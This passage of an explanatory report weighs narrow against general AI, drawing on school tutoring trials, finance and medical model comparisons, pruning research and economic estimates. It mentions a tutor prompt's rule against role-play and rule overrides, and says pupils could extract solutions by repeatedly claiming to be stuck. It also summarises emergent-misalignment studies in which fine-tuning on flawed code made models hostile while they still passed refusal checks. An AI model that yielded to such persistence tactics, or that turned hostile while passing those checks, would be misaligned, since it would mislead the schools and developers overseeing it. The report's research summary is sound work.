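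Even pupils who use the software regularly may not use it as its designers intended. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the computer records from the RAND trial and found that pupils often moved on from a section without having shown mastery. The 95% threshold in the formula has little effect if a class has to start the next chapter on schedule. *Ed tech is profitable. It is also mostly useless*, in The Straits Times, reported that pupils at a middle school in Kansas found another adaptive mathematics program repetitive and turned to other things on their laptops. The school blocked YouTube and Spotify, but the pupils found ways around the block.

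Adaptive learning programs are among the easiest AI systems to control. They can show an exercise and record an answer, and a teacher can end the session at any time. The most likely harm is that a pupil spends months on the wrong work because the software's estimate of what they know is wrong. A busy teacher may not notice, especially if they leave the room. In Rajasthan, observers found the teacher present in only about half of their checks during lab periods. Occasional paper tests, set by someone other than the software company, would catch most of these errors.

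## School tutors built on general language models

Unlike Mindspark and Cognitive Tutor, a tutor built on a general language model can answer questions its designers never thought of, but it can also write out the whole solution for the pupil. Developers try to prevent this by instructing the model to give only hints, having an adult check its messages, or keeping pupils away from the model. Four trials between 2023 and 2025 tested different arrangements, and three used OpenAI's GPT-4.

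### A plain chatbot and a restricted one in Turkey

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared two chatbots at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn term of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each class to practise with only its books and notes, with a plain chatbot or with a restricted one. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the pupils worked on practice problems and then took an exam without help. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem.

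Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and looked identical. The plain one was instructed to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's requests. The restricted one was instructed to give small hints without giving the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. The table shows average scores out of 100. The chatbot groups' averages are calculated from the estimated differences.

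| | Books and notes only | Plain chatbot | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had only their books, but 17% lower in the exam. The restricted chatbot more than doubled practice scores and avoided the drop in exam scores, but its users did no better in the exam than the pupils with only books. Given the margin of error, the restricted chatbot is unlikely to have raised exam scores by more than about 0.08 standard deviations.

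The plain chatbot was also bad at mathematics. Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes don't seem to explain the harm. If its faulty reasoning had misled pupils, they should have done worst on exam questions that matched the problems it often got wrong, and there was no clear sign of this. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic slips lowered pupils' scores about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although high-school pupils should find arithmetic slips easier to spot. Many pupils were probably copying answers without reading the working. Consistent with this, they mostly asked the plain chatbot for the answer.

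The trial covered only one school, and pupils sat the exam straight after practice, so the trial did not measure what they remembered weeks later. The restricted chatbot had the correct solutions and a ban on revealing them, while the plain one had neither. The analysis of errors suggests that the ban mattered more, but the trial did not test the two separately.

### Advice for human tutors in the United States

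In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that advised tutors rather than pupils. They worked with FEV Tutor, whose staff teach mathematics by text chat, and randomly gave about half of 783 tutors a button to request the model's advice. The model was GPT-4, according to *LLM Support for Tutors*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It suggested three replies to a pupil's mistake, using strategies that the researchers had collected from experienced teachers. The tutor could edit the replies, ask for others or ignore them.

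The trial ran for about seven weeks in spring 2024 with 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6, all of whom had scored below grade level on the previous year's state test. Pupils passed the short end-of-lesson test in 66% of sessions if their tutor had the tool and 62% if not. Among the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate rose from 56% to 65%, about the level the highest-rated tutors reached without the tool. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the tool is expertise-levelling. Tutors who had it asked pupils to explain their reasoning about 10% more often, though some complained that its suggestions were too advanced for the children.

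Wang and colleagues estimate that having access to the button raised the pass rate by 4 percentage points, and that using it in a session raised the rate by 14. These estimates imply that tutors used it in only about 29% of sessions (4 ÷ 14).

The researchers had planned to judge the tool by end-of-year test scores, but these showed no significant gain. Most pupils had worked with some tutors who had the tool and some who didn't, which left little difference to measure. The team roughly estimated that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations. This effect is tiny, but the tool costs only about $20 per tutor per year.

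### After-school English in Nigeria

In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) tested an after-school English programme in Nigeria for pupils in the first year of senior secondary school. In mid-2024, teachers led 800 pupils through exercises with Microsoft Copilot, an ordinary free chatbot based on GPT-4 (Vota, 2025). The programme ran for 12 sessions over six weeks.

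De Simone and colleagues report a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English is a better guide, because pupils outside the programme had little chance to learn about the other two. Contractor and Reyes (2026) compare earlier trials in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* and put the English gain at 0.24 for 759 pupils. They also list a gain of 0.21 on a school examination, which is more convincing because the researchers did not write it.

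As in the Delhi trial of Mindspark, pupils in the programme got extra hours of teaching and the comparison group did not. A teacher with a good workbook might have achieved some of the gain. Pupils who attended more sessions improved more, according to ZME Science, but they may also have been keener. Floods, strikes and after-school jobs kept others away. Jaiyeola, in *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks*, reported a gain equal to 1.5 to 2 years of schooling. This figure, like the years of learning claimed in Andhra Pradesh, is large partly because pupils learn so little in an ordinary year.

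### Checked messages in British schools

In the UK trial, a qualified teacher approved every message before a pupil saw it. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics website, ran the trial for seven weeks in five secondary schools that use the site (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). The 165 pupils were 13 to 15 years old. When they got a question wrong, 91 of them received a prewritten hint and the other 74 entered a text chat. In each chat, chosen at random, a human tutor either wrote the messages or checked drafts from LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. Eedi gave the model the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the misconception that probably caused it.

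| Share of cases in which the pupil | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake at the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Eventually got a question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best measure of learning because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 points, but the plausible range is −1.4 to 12.4, so it may have had no real advantage. It is safer to conclude that the checked drafts were about as good as an experienced tutor's messages, and that both were better than a hint.

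The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of the model's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later found five factual errors and nothing harmful in the full set of drafts. Of their edits, 44% adjusted the pace, often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor recalled that pupils would typically say they knew what they were doing and ask to leave.

No pupils received unchecked drafts from LearnLM, so the trial can't show how much the checking contributed. It also can't show the effect of using LearnLM for a whole term, because pupils moved between human and AI sessions. Tutors said the drafts let them help several pupils at once. This would be the main economic benefit because it would reduce the cost of each lesson, but the trial could not measure it. Google also has an interest in the result because it sells the model.

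### How much the restrictions and the adults mattered

Only the Turkish trial changed the restrictions while keeping the model and the lessons the same. It provides strong evidence that a page of instructions can determine whether GPT-4 harms learning. The positive results from the other countries can't be ranked against it because the pupils and the alternatives used for comparison were different.

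The Nigerian pupils used a chatbot that would normally write an essay for anyone who asked, but they still did better on an examination. This suggests that a teacher's supervision of how pupils use a chatbot may substitute for restrictions in the software, at least in a class that meets for one purpose.

None of the four trials compared the same chatbot with and without a teacher, and studies of other software give mixed evidence on whether adult support helps. In Uttar Pradesh, having someone supervise the sessions increased pupils' use of Khan Academy and raised their mathematics scores. But *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an American study of a reading program in which human tutors got children to use the program more without improving their results. Adults may help mainly when they influence how pupils use the software as well as how long they use it.

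### Larger and longer trials in 2026

Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of an AI tutor in public schools. The trial lasted from 2024 to 2026 and took place in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. They randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual mix of small-group teaching and other practice software. Much like the restricted chatbot in Turkey, Khanmigo gives hints and questions instead of answers.

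Scores in the grades with Khanmigo rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. In its own account of the trial, Khan Academy emphasises a figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. The lower figures also cover pupils who left the remedial sessions, some because they had improved.

The chatbot may not have caused even the lower gain. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, but Oreopoulos and Low found a gain per hour of practice similar to earlier estimates for the site alone. Pupils hardly used the tutor. Although 96% of them tried it at least once, the typical pupil sent it no messages on two thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one or two words long or came from clicking a suggested prompt, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or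 a step of reasoning. Khan Academy's leaders have called the tutor "a non-event" for most pupils, and in 2026 they redesigned it to start automatically during practice.

The Tennessee trial confirms that a restricted tutor does no obvious harm, but it also undermines the hope, based on shorter trials, that access to a good tutor would be enough. Pupils in Tennessee had to ask for help, and those struggling most may not have known what to ask. In the UK trial, the website opened the chat as soon as a pupil made a mistake, and in Nigeria a teacher told the class what to do.

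Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI (2026) had a much better result in a trial with 1,763 pupils at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in 24 classes used Gemini's Guided Learning, a mode that takes pupils through a problem in steps, in half of their mathematics lessons, while 24 other classes continued as usual. Their paper, *Teaching with Gemini*, reports a gain of 0.258 standard deviations from at most 12 hours of planned use. Because the classes used the chatbot during ordinary lessons, extra teaching time can't explain this gain, though it might explain the one in Nigeria.

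The result supports the Nigerian finding that a chatbot can help when a teacher organises its use, but with some caveats. The AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test but only 1,423 in the "balance panel", apparently those tested both before and after. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year (0.258 ÷ 1.7 and 0.258 ÷ 1.2). Eight weeks is also too short to tell whether classes would keep using the chatbot, or keep gaining from it, over a whole school year.

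The finding that plain chatbots harm learning now looks less general. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned some of the students to have unrestricted access to ChatGPT and the rest to work without AI. On tests taken without help, the students who had access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others the same day and 0.21 higher a week later.

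The results may differ from those in Turkey because people used the chatbot differently. Using the conversation logs, Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9% as having it do the work for them. That 9% handed in better essays on the first day but had lost their advantage when they wrote without help a week later. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so the contrast between the groups may partly reflect ability or motivation. Still, it fits what happened in Turkey, where most pupils asked for answers.

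None of the large 2026 trials retested Tutor CoPilot or the checked drafts used in the UK trial, so the evidence for both still comes from short experiments. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a five-month trial with 770 high-school pupils in Taipei. Both groups used the same chatbot and only the order of the problems differed, so the trial tested adaptive sequencing, the method behind the older software. Adak, Hazra and colleagues reviewed the field in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) and found especially little evidence on whether pupils can apply what they learned to new problems or remember it later.

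### Wrong answers, dependence and ways round the rules

LearnLM made five errors in 3,617 drafts in the UK trial, a far lower error rate than that of the chatbot that got half its answers wrong. The improvement is partly due to a newer model, but the LearnLM team also gave the model prepared explanations for each question, as the Turkish teachers did for their restricted chatbot. Such explanations prevent errors only on problems that someone has worked through in advance. They also suit mathematics better than history or literature, where a question may have several defensible answers.

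Better models will give fewer wrong answers, but they won't necessarily make the plain chatbot safer for learning. If pupils in Turkey did badly because they copied, a chatbot that is nearly always right would give them even more reason to copy, and their practice scores would rise further above their exam scores.

Pupils are unlikely to notice when a chatbot has not helped them learn. In Turkey, those who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the restricted one thought they had done better in the exam when they had not. A teacher who looks only at homework will also be misled. Regular tests without AI are the obvious check, and they add little work because schools already hold them.

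Pupils can also easily test restrictions written as instructions. The Turkish chatbot was instructed to ignore requests to play a role or override its rules, presumably because pupils would try both. It was also instructed to give more information to anyone who was still struggling, so a patient pupil could get much of the solution by repeatedly claiming to be stuck. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that few researchers have followed real conversations over time, and that no earlier study had looked at whether a restricted tutor changes its help when a pupil stays stuck.

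The simplest way for students to get around a restricted tutor is to open an unrestricted one. In Turkey, the laptops opened to the tutoring program, and two adults watched to make sure students didn't visit other websites. Few schools can supervise students this closely every day, and nobody does so at home. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* cites surveys in which 46% of college students in science and technical subjects used AI as a shortcut to answers, while 54% used it to support their own reasoning.

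Stricter rules have drawbacks too. The British pupils got annoyed when the model kept asking questions, and the Tennessee pupils mostly ignored a tutor that did not give them answers. Developers have to make the tutor helpful enough that pupils will use it, but not so helpful that it does the work for them. The UK tutors managed this partly by knowing when to let a child move on.

### A narrow use of somebody else's model

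As products, these tutors have almost no autonomy. They send text to a pupil or a human tutor, and an adult can end the session. The worst harm in the trials was that some pupils learned less mathematics. This supports the claim that schools can gain something from AI without autonomous agents, although the gains in the longest trial were small and may not have come from the AI.

The trials do not support the stronger claim that schools could have these benefits without general models, because the tutors were narrow only in how they were used. OpenAI and Google supplied the ability to understand a confused question and reply in plain language, and in Nigeria the product was a general chatbot that the lesson plan confined to English. Prices such as $20 per tutor, or about $15 per pupil per year for the Tennessee programme, are possible because the developers can spread the cost of building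 a model over millions of other users.

A school also has little control over a model that another company owns. Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues at Khan Academy call language models "opaque black boxes" in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), and say that developers need live experiments to measure the effect of every change. They list new models and new instructions among the changes that affected Khanmigo's results, so two classes that use it a year apart may not have the same tutor.

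The models in the four main trials are also old. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by October 2026 developers had replaced it and Gemini 2.0 Flash several times. Newer models are far more capable, but pupils may not learn more from them. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies of university students, found no significant difference between the effects of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. When Google published the UK results in 2025, it already had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and advised anyone repeating the trial to use it. A school that buys a tutor because of that trial will get a different model from the one the pupils used.

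## Whether a narrow tool can do without a general model

The school tutors all depended on a general model that somebody else had built. Developers can also train a model on one field from the start, or shrink a general model until it does only one job well. Training on one field is the only method that needs no general model, so the claim that narrow AI could replace general AI depends on how well that method works.

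### Three ways to get a narrow tool

A model trained on one field, such as the one that predicted chip yields at Hitachi ABB, learns only from examples of its own task. It has no other abilities that a user could unlock or that could help it handle unfamiliar inputs.

Developers can shrink a general model in two ways. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large model's answers in one field. In pruning, developers delete the parts of the network that seem to matter least for the task, then train the rest a little more to recover lost performance. Either way, the small model gets some of its ability from the large one.

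Confining a general model through its instructions and permissions leaves it intact, so it keeps everything it knows behind those barriers.

| Method | Is a general model needed? | What remains of its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one field | No | Nothing, because there was no general model |
| Distil or prune | Yes, during development | Some, and it is hard to know which |
| Confine | Yes, for every answer | All of them |

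Many products sold as specialised models are harder to classify as narrow or general. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports that developers who want a model for one field today typically "fine-tune" a general one, continuing its training on examples from that field. Fine-tuning makes the model better at the chosen task, but it isn't designed to remove the model's other abilities.

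A cautious government might let a few laboratories keep general models under guard and release only distilled or pruned versions, provided distillation and pruning removed the dangerous abilities.

### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that the financial data company Bloomberg built for finance. The model has 50 billion parameters and was trained on 512 chips for about 53 days. Just over half of its training text came from financial documents dated from 2007 to 2022, such as company filings and news. The rest was general, so the model was not purely narrow. It beat three general models, with between 20 and 176 billion parameters, on four of five public financial tasks.

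Its lead did not last long. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which had no special training in finance. They also included small models other researchers had trained for each task. The scores are out of 100.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for that task |
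|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |
| Judging whether news and posts are positive | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of these four tasks, by far the most on the one that required numerical reasoning. But the small models won easily at classifying headlines and finding names, where the answer is a label. Three of the four small models were first trained on general text, so only the name-finding model supports training on one field from the start.

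The result says less about specialisation than it seems to, because GPT-4 also had far more computing power behind it. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where tokens are words or pieces of words. BloombergGPT trained on 569 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 50.6 billion × 569 billion, or about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. By the estimate Aguirre uses, GPT-4 took more than 100 times as much. A financial model on that scale might have beaten GPT-4, but a company that serves one industry would struggle to pay for it.

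### Medical tools against general models

Medicine has some of the most recent comparisons, and they contradict each other. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*, tested general models against two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that on questions from the American medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. In realistic medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and the two specialised tools just over 60%. The general models also did better on questions from practising doctors.

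A reviewer of the study's first version wrote in the journal's *Peer Review File* that the design had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests.

Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and had 149 doctors compare pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. Each system's score is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

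| System | Score for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence's biggest lead was in source quality. But the questions came from its own users, and the company sent out the surveys. Feng and colleagues checked for bias by adding questions from an outside collection and separating doctors with OpenEvidence accounts from those without. OpenEvidence stayed ahead in both checks, though by less on the outside questions. GPT-5.5 was also at a disadvantage because its answers were usually shorter, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

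The two studies partly measured different things. A general model may answer more examination questions correctly, while a doctor with a patient waiting may prefer an answer with good references. Neither result shows which tool is better for patients, and Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, notes a lack of independent evidence on that question.

OpenEvidence is a large language model trained on medical literature and answers questions from dozens of specialties. Its success supports the case for careful customisation, as Feng and colleagues say, but does not show that doctors could manage with a tool as narrow as a weed detector.

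Extra medical training alone seems to help less. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared some medical models with the general models they were built from, on questions about scientific papers. The scores were often similar, and several general models did better. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that, apart from Google's MedGemma, medically fine-tuned models did not beat general ones on questions about HIV. *LiveMedBench* (2026) also found general models ahead, with GPT-5.2 scoring highest at 39.2%. MedGemma matched one general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both scored only about 6%.

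### Speed and cost

Narrow models have a clearer advantage where a system has to react quickly. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters* (2026), a tiny model trained to play the shooting game DOOM killed 178 opponents in ten games. Four general language models killed 13 in total, although some had nearly 100,000 times as many parameters. They were not the best models available, and they received the screen as text characters and distances, not as a picture. But the advantage is real for moving machines. A weed sprayer at full speed covers almost 7 metres a second, so if its model took two seconds to answer, the sprayer would already be 13 metres past the weed.

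For work that can wait, the savings from using a smaller model vary greatly. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a new computer chip, cites an estimate by Peter Belcak and colleagues that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the requests that three agent programs sent to large ones. If all requests cost the same and the small model is 20 times cheaper, moving those requests to it would cut the bill by 38% to 67%. The report is not a neutral source for these figures, because its chip would benefit from wider use of small models.

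*From Small to Large* (2026) compared the prices of twelve models on medical questions. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $3.29 per thousand correct answers and DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.32, but their accuracy differed by one percentage point. The cheapest models were much worse, however, and most of the smaller ones fell well short of human experts.

*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) promotes a diagnostic system that uses a small medical model and calls its cost advantage "material". By the paper's own figures, 10,000 cases a year would cost $72 with that system, $110 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $128 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The saving is large as a percentage, but it is at most $56 a year, which is too little to determine any hospital's choice of diagnostic tool.

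*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes a way to make the choice. Developers should pick the model with the highest value of

performance in the field ÷ (energy use + λ × cost)

where λ reflects the limits on where and how people can use the model. The idea is to stop paying for generality that a task doesn't need. But the formula could favour a bad model that is very cheap. If one model is right 60% of the time and another 95%, at twice the combined energy and cost, the first scores 60 and the second 47.5. The paper also says that a model should reach expert level in its field, and this condition would have to come before the formula.

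Cheap models are not necessarily narrow. DeepSeek V4 Flash is a small general model, so a school or clinic that bought it to save money would still have a system that can do many things besides the task it was bought for.

### Why some narrow skills need broad training

Michaud and colleagues used an artificial puzzle to find out when a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data. The network received 64 random binary digits and a code specifying which of them counted. It had to determine whether the number of ones among those digits was odd or even. Four easy versions each used their own set of 4 digits, and a hard version used all 16 of those digits.

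A network can hardly learn the hard version gradually, because using 15 of the 16 digits gives no better results than guessing. Of 40 networks trained only on the hard version, none had learned it after two billion examples. With the easy versions mixed in, 27 out of 40 learned it within the same number of examples, and most of those needed only a tenth as many.

The easy versions probably helped because the network could reuse their answers:

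odd or even (16 digits) = odd or even (the four answers for 4 digits each)

Once an early layer had computed those four answers, a later layer only had to combine them. Something similar may explain why general models are so good at specialised work. A model that answers questions about company accounts needs arithmetic and ordinary English, and may learn both more easily from broad text than from accounts alone.

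Michaud and colleagues call their puzzle "fairly contrived" and do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that driverless cars do not need to learn from huge amounts of text. The weather models and the chip factory's model also learned from data in their own fields. Narrow training seems to work best when the input is measurements or images and the task has a clear right answer, and less well when people can ask anything in their own words.

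### Why skills are hard to cut out

If a general model kept each skill in its own set of artificial neurons, developers could delete the neurons for the skills they did not want. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two groups of puzzles, then tried to keep the ability to solve only one group. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to those puzzles and retrained the network briefly. The retraining often restored some of its ability at the other puzzles too. In some networks, though, the two skills were separate enough to remove one completely.

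Training the network further on the puzzles it was meant to solve, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, gave better results. In the paper's example, this made it possible to delete more neurons, and the unwanted skill did not come back.

The researchers next tried pruning Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise in the programming language Python. For a given final size and amount of new training data, the pruned model predicted Python code better than models they distilled or trained from scratch. This comparison doesn't count Llama's original training, so it shows the advantage of pruning for someone who already has a general model.

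Deleting parts at random worked about as well, after retraining, as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant to Python, so Llama apparently does not store its knowledge of Python in a separate place. The researchers didn't test what else the pruned models could do, so nobody can conclude from this experiment that a model pruned for programming has lost its knowledge of chemistry.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

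Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that developers did not intend to change. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models they had fine-tuned to write code with security flaws also gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as questions about power and society. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the work that followed. Other researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, in models from three developers. A very small adjustment to a model's parameters could be enough to cause it. An affected model may still refuse a plainly harmful request, so a test that checks only for refusals could miss the change.

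Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* as broad but uneven, since a model may answer some questions badly and others normally. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. None of the training schedules they tried clearly avoided the problem while teaching the narrow task equally well. Other researchers had more success by penalizing changes to the model's other answers during fine-tuning.

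These experiments used deliberately bad examples, so they do not suggest that fine-tuning a model on sound farming advice would make it hostile. But a company could train on bad examples without noticing. A weed classifier trained on mislabelled photographs would only get worse at finding weeds, while a crop-advice model fine-tuned on dangerous pesticide recommendations might also behave badly on subjects the company never thought to test.

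### Keeping a general model to one purpose

Instructions do not change a model's parameters, but models do not follow them reliably. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave 20 models a specific purpose and tested whether they accepted suitable questions and refused the rest. The best, from Mistral, scored about 80%, and Llama-3 scored 24%. Reminding the models in the prompt of their purpose or of the user's actual question helped considerably. All 20 were models that anyone can download, and newer ones may do better.

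Most failures of this kind are harmless, such as a mathematics tutor chatting about football. But instructions are an equally weak barrier when a developer relies on them to keep the tutor from discussing explosives. Limits on what the model can access are more reliable, but developers can remove them, and companies are under pressure to turn tools into agents.

### A rule for choosing narrow tools

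Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that public services should prefer narrow tools wherever they are viable. They developed the argument for British policing, in a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. In their view, the police should choose a narrow tool if it could solve the problem and they have the data and expertise to build it. If the police use a general model anyway, they should record why a narrow one would not do.

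The argument is mainly about testing. To build a narrow tool, developers have to define a correct answer and collect examples, so they can count the tool's errors and compare them between ethnic groups. When a general model summarizes a witness statement, there is no single correct summary to compare its output with. An officer who checks the summary properly has to read the whole statement, which takes up most of the time saved. Relins and Birks would pause the use of general models in police operations until researchers know how to evaluate them there.

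They also say that "the distinction must follow the model, not the wrapper". A system that uses a general model at any step would count as general, however narrow the product looks. Under this rule, the chatbot tutors would be general AI, and so would a narrow crime classifier if a language model prepared its data.

This goes too far in some cases. If a general model can only choose one of six labels for a headline, its errors are as easy to count as a narrow model's, and Li and colleagues counted them. Relins and Birks are more convincing when they say that such a result applies to one version of a model and may not hold after an update. They also concede that narrow tools will often not be viable and have a poor record in criminal justice. Their rule leaves open how much accuracy the police should give up to have a tool they can test.

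The opposing view is that narrowness makes systems brittle, as *Depth Over Breadth* says of models trained only on invoices. For example, the small name-finder in Li and colleagues' comparison scored 83 on financial agreements after training on similar ones, but only 17 after training on text from elsewhere. GPT-4 scored 36 with no examples and 57 with twenty.

Brittleness is a smaller problem for a factory that makes the same chips every week and tests each one than for a police force that faces new situations every day. The rule therefore works best for stable tasks with measurable results, and narrow models already handle many of these. It would mainly stop organisations from replacing a good narrow tool with a chatbot because the chatbot is easier to set up.

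### Whether ability in one field carries over

Writing on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson bets that becoming superhuman in a few fields mostly would not make it much easier for an AI to learn everything else. He thinks that intelligence consists largely of knowing how to do many particular things, and that even an AI that rapidly improved itself at mathematics and programming would take decades to spread through the economy.

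The evidence so far is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 models that were good at mathematics. Some also did better in other fields, while others did not. All were language models that already had broad knowledge, so the results may not apply to a system trained on mathematics alone.

Michaud and colleagues raise a similar question: whether a general model contains many separate skills or gets its abilities from a single underlying method. If the skills are separate, developers should be able to extract good specialists from the model, but if they come from a single method, a specialist as strong as the general model could be hard to make.

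If Hanson is right, a system built for mathematics is unlikely to become a capable general agent, which supports the safety case for narrow AI. But progress in one field would do little for the others, and farms, factories and schools would each have to wait for their own tools. If he is wrong, general models will probably keep overtaking specialised ones, and regulators could not assume that a system with superhuman ability in one field would stay narrow.

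## What gains in three sectors would add to an economy

Even if every farm, factory and school had a working tool, the effect on national income would depend on those sectors' share of the economy. Economists have a simple rule for adding up such gains.

### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten published the rule in 1978. When one industry becomes slightly more productive, the whole economy's productivity rises by that gain multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use. For several industries, the effects add up:

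gain for the economy ≈ sum over all industries of (sales ÷ GDP) × (the industry's own gain)

The rule also applies to losses. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output falls by 2% (0.2 × 10%).

Firms sell to one another, so their total sales exceed GDP. Suppose a country produces only bread. If a farmer sells $40 of wheat to a baker, who sells $100 of bread, GDP is $100 but total sales are $140. If the baker learns to make 10% more bread from the same flour and labour, GDP rises by 10%. If the farmer grows 10% more wheat with the same land and labour, the extra wheat is worth $4 and GDP rises by 4%.

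Statistical offices usually measure an industry's size by its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Value added can be used instead of sales if the gain is also measured in value added. The baker's value added is $60, so an extra $10 of bread raises it by 16.7%, and 0.6 × 16.7% gives the same 10% as before. Multiplying the 10% gain in bread by the 60% share would give 6%, which is too low.

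Most trials measure output rather than value added. Phone advice for farmers raised yields by about 4%. On a farm that spends a quarter of its revenue on seed, fertiliser and other purchases, 4% more crop from the same inputs raises value added by 5.3% (4 ÷ 75).

The theorem is exact only for very small changes in an economy with competitive markets. It gives the effect after workers, prices and suppliers have fully adjusted, but not how long the adjustment takes.

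### Acemoglu's estimate

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the same logic to tasks instead of industries. He multiplied four numbers: the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could do, the share of those tasks that would be profitable to automate, the average cost saving, and labour's share of value added. Over ten years, the gain in total factor productivity is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

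which is about 0.07% a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares his inputs with those of the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and with three scenarios by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues. The table includes the most extreme of the three.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 50% |
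| Share of those tasks that firms hand to AI | 23% | 50% | 60% |
| Cost saving on each | 27% | 40% | 55% |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 13.4% in six years |

(Korinek and colleagues give the cost saving on a logarithmic scale, as 0.8, which is equivalent to about 55%.)

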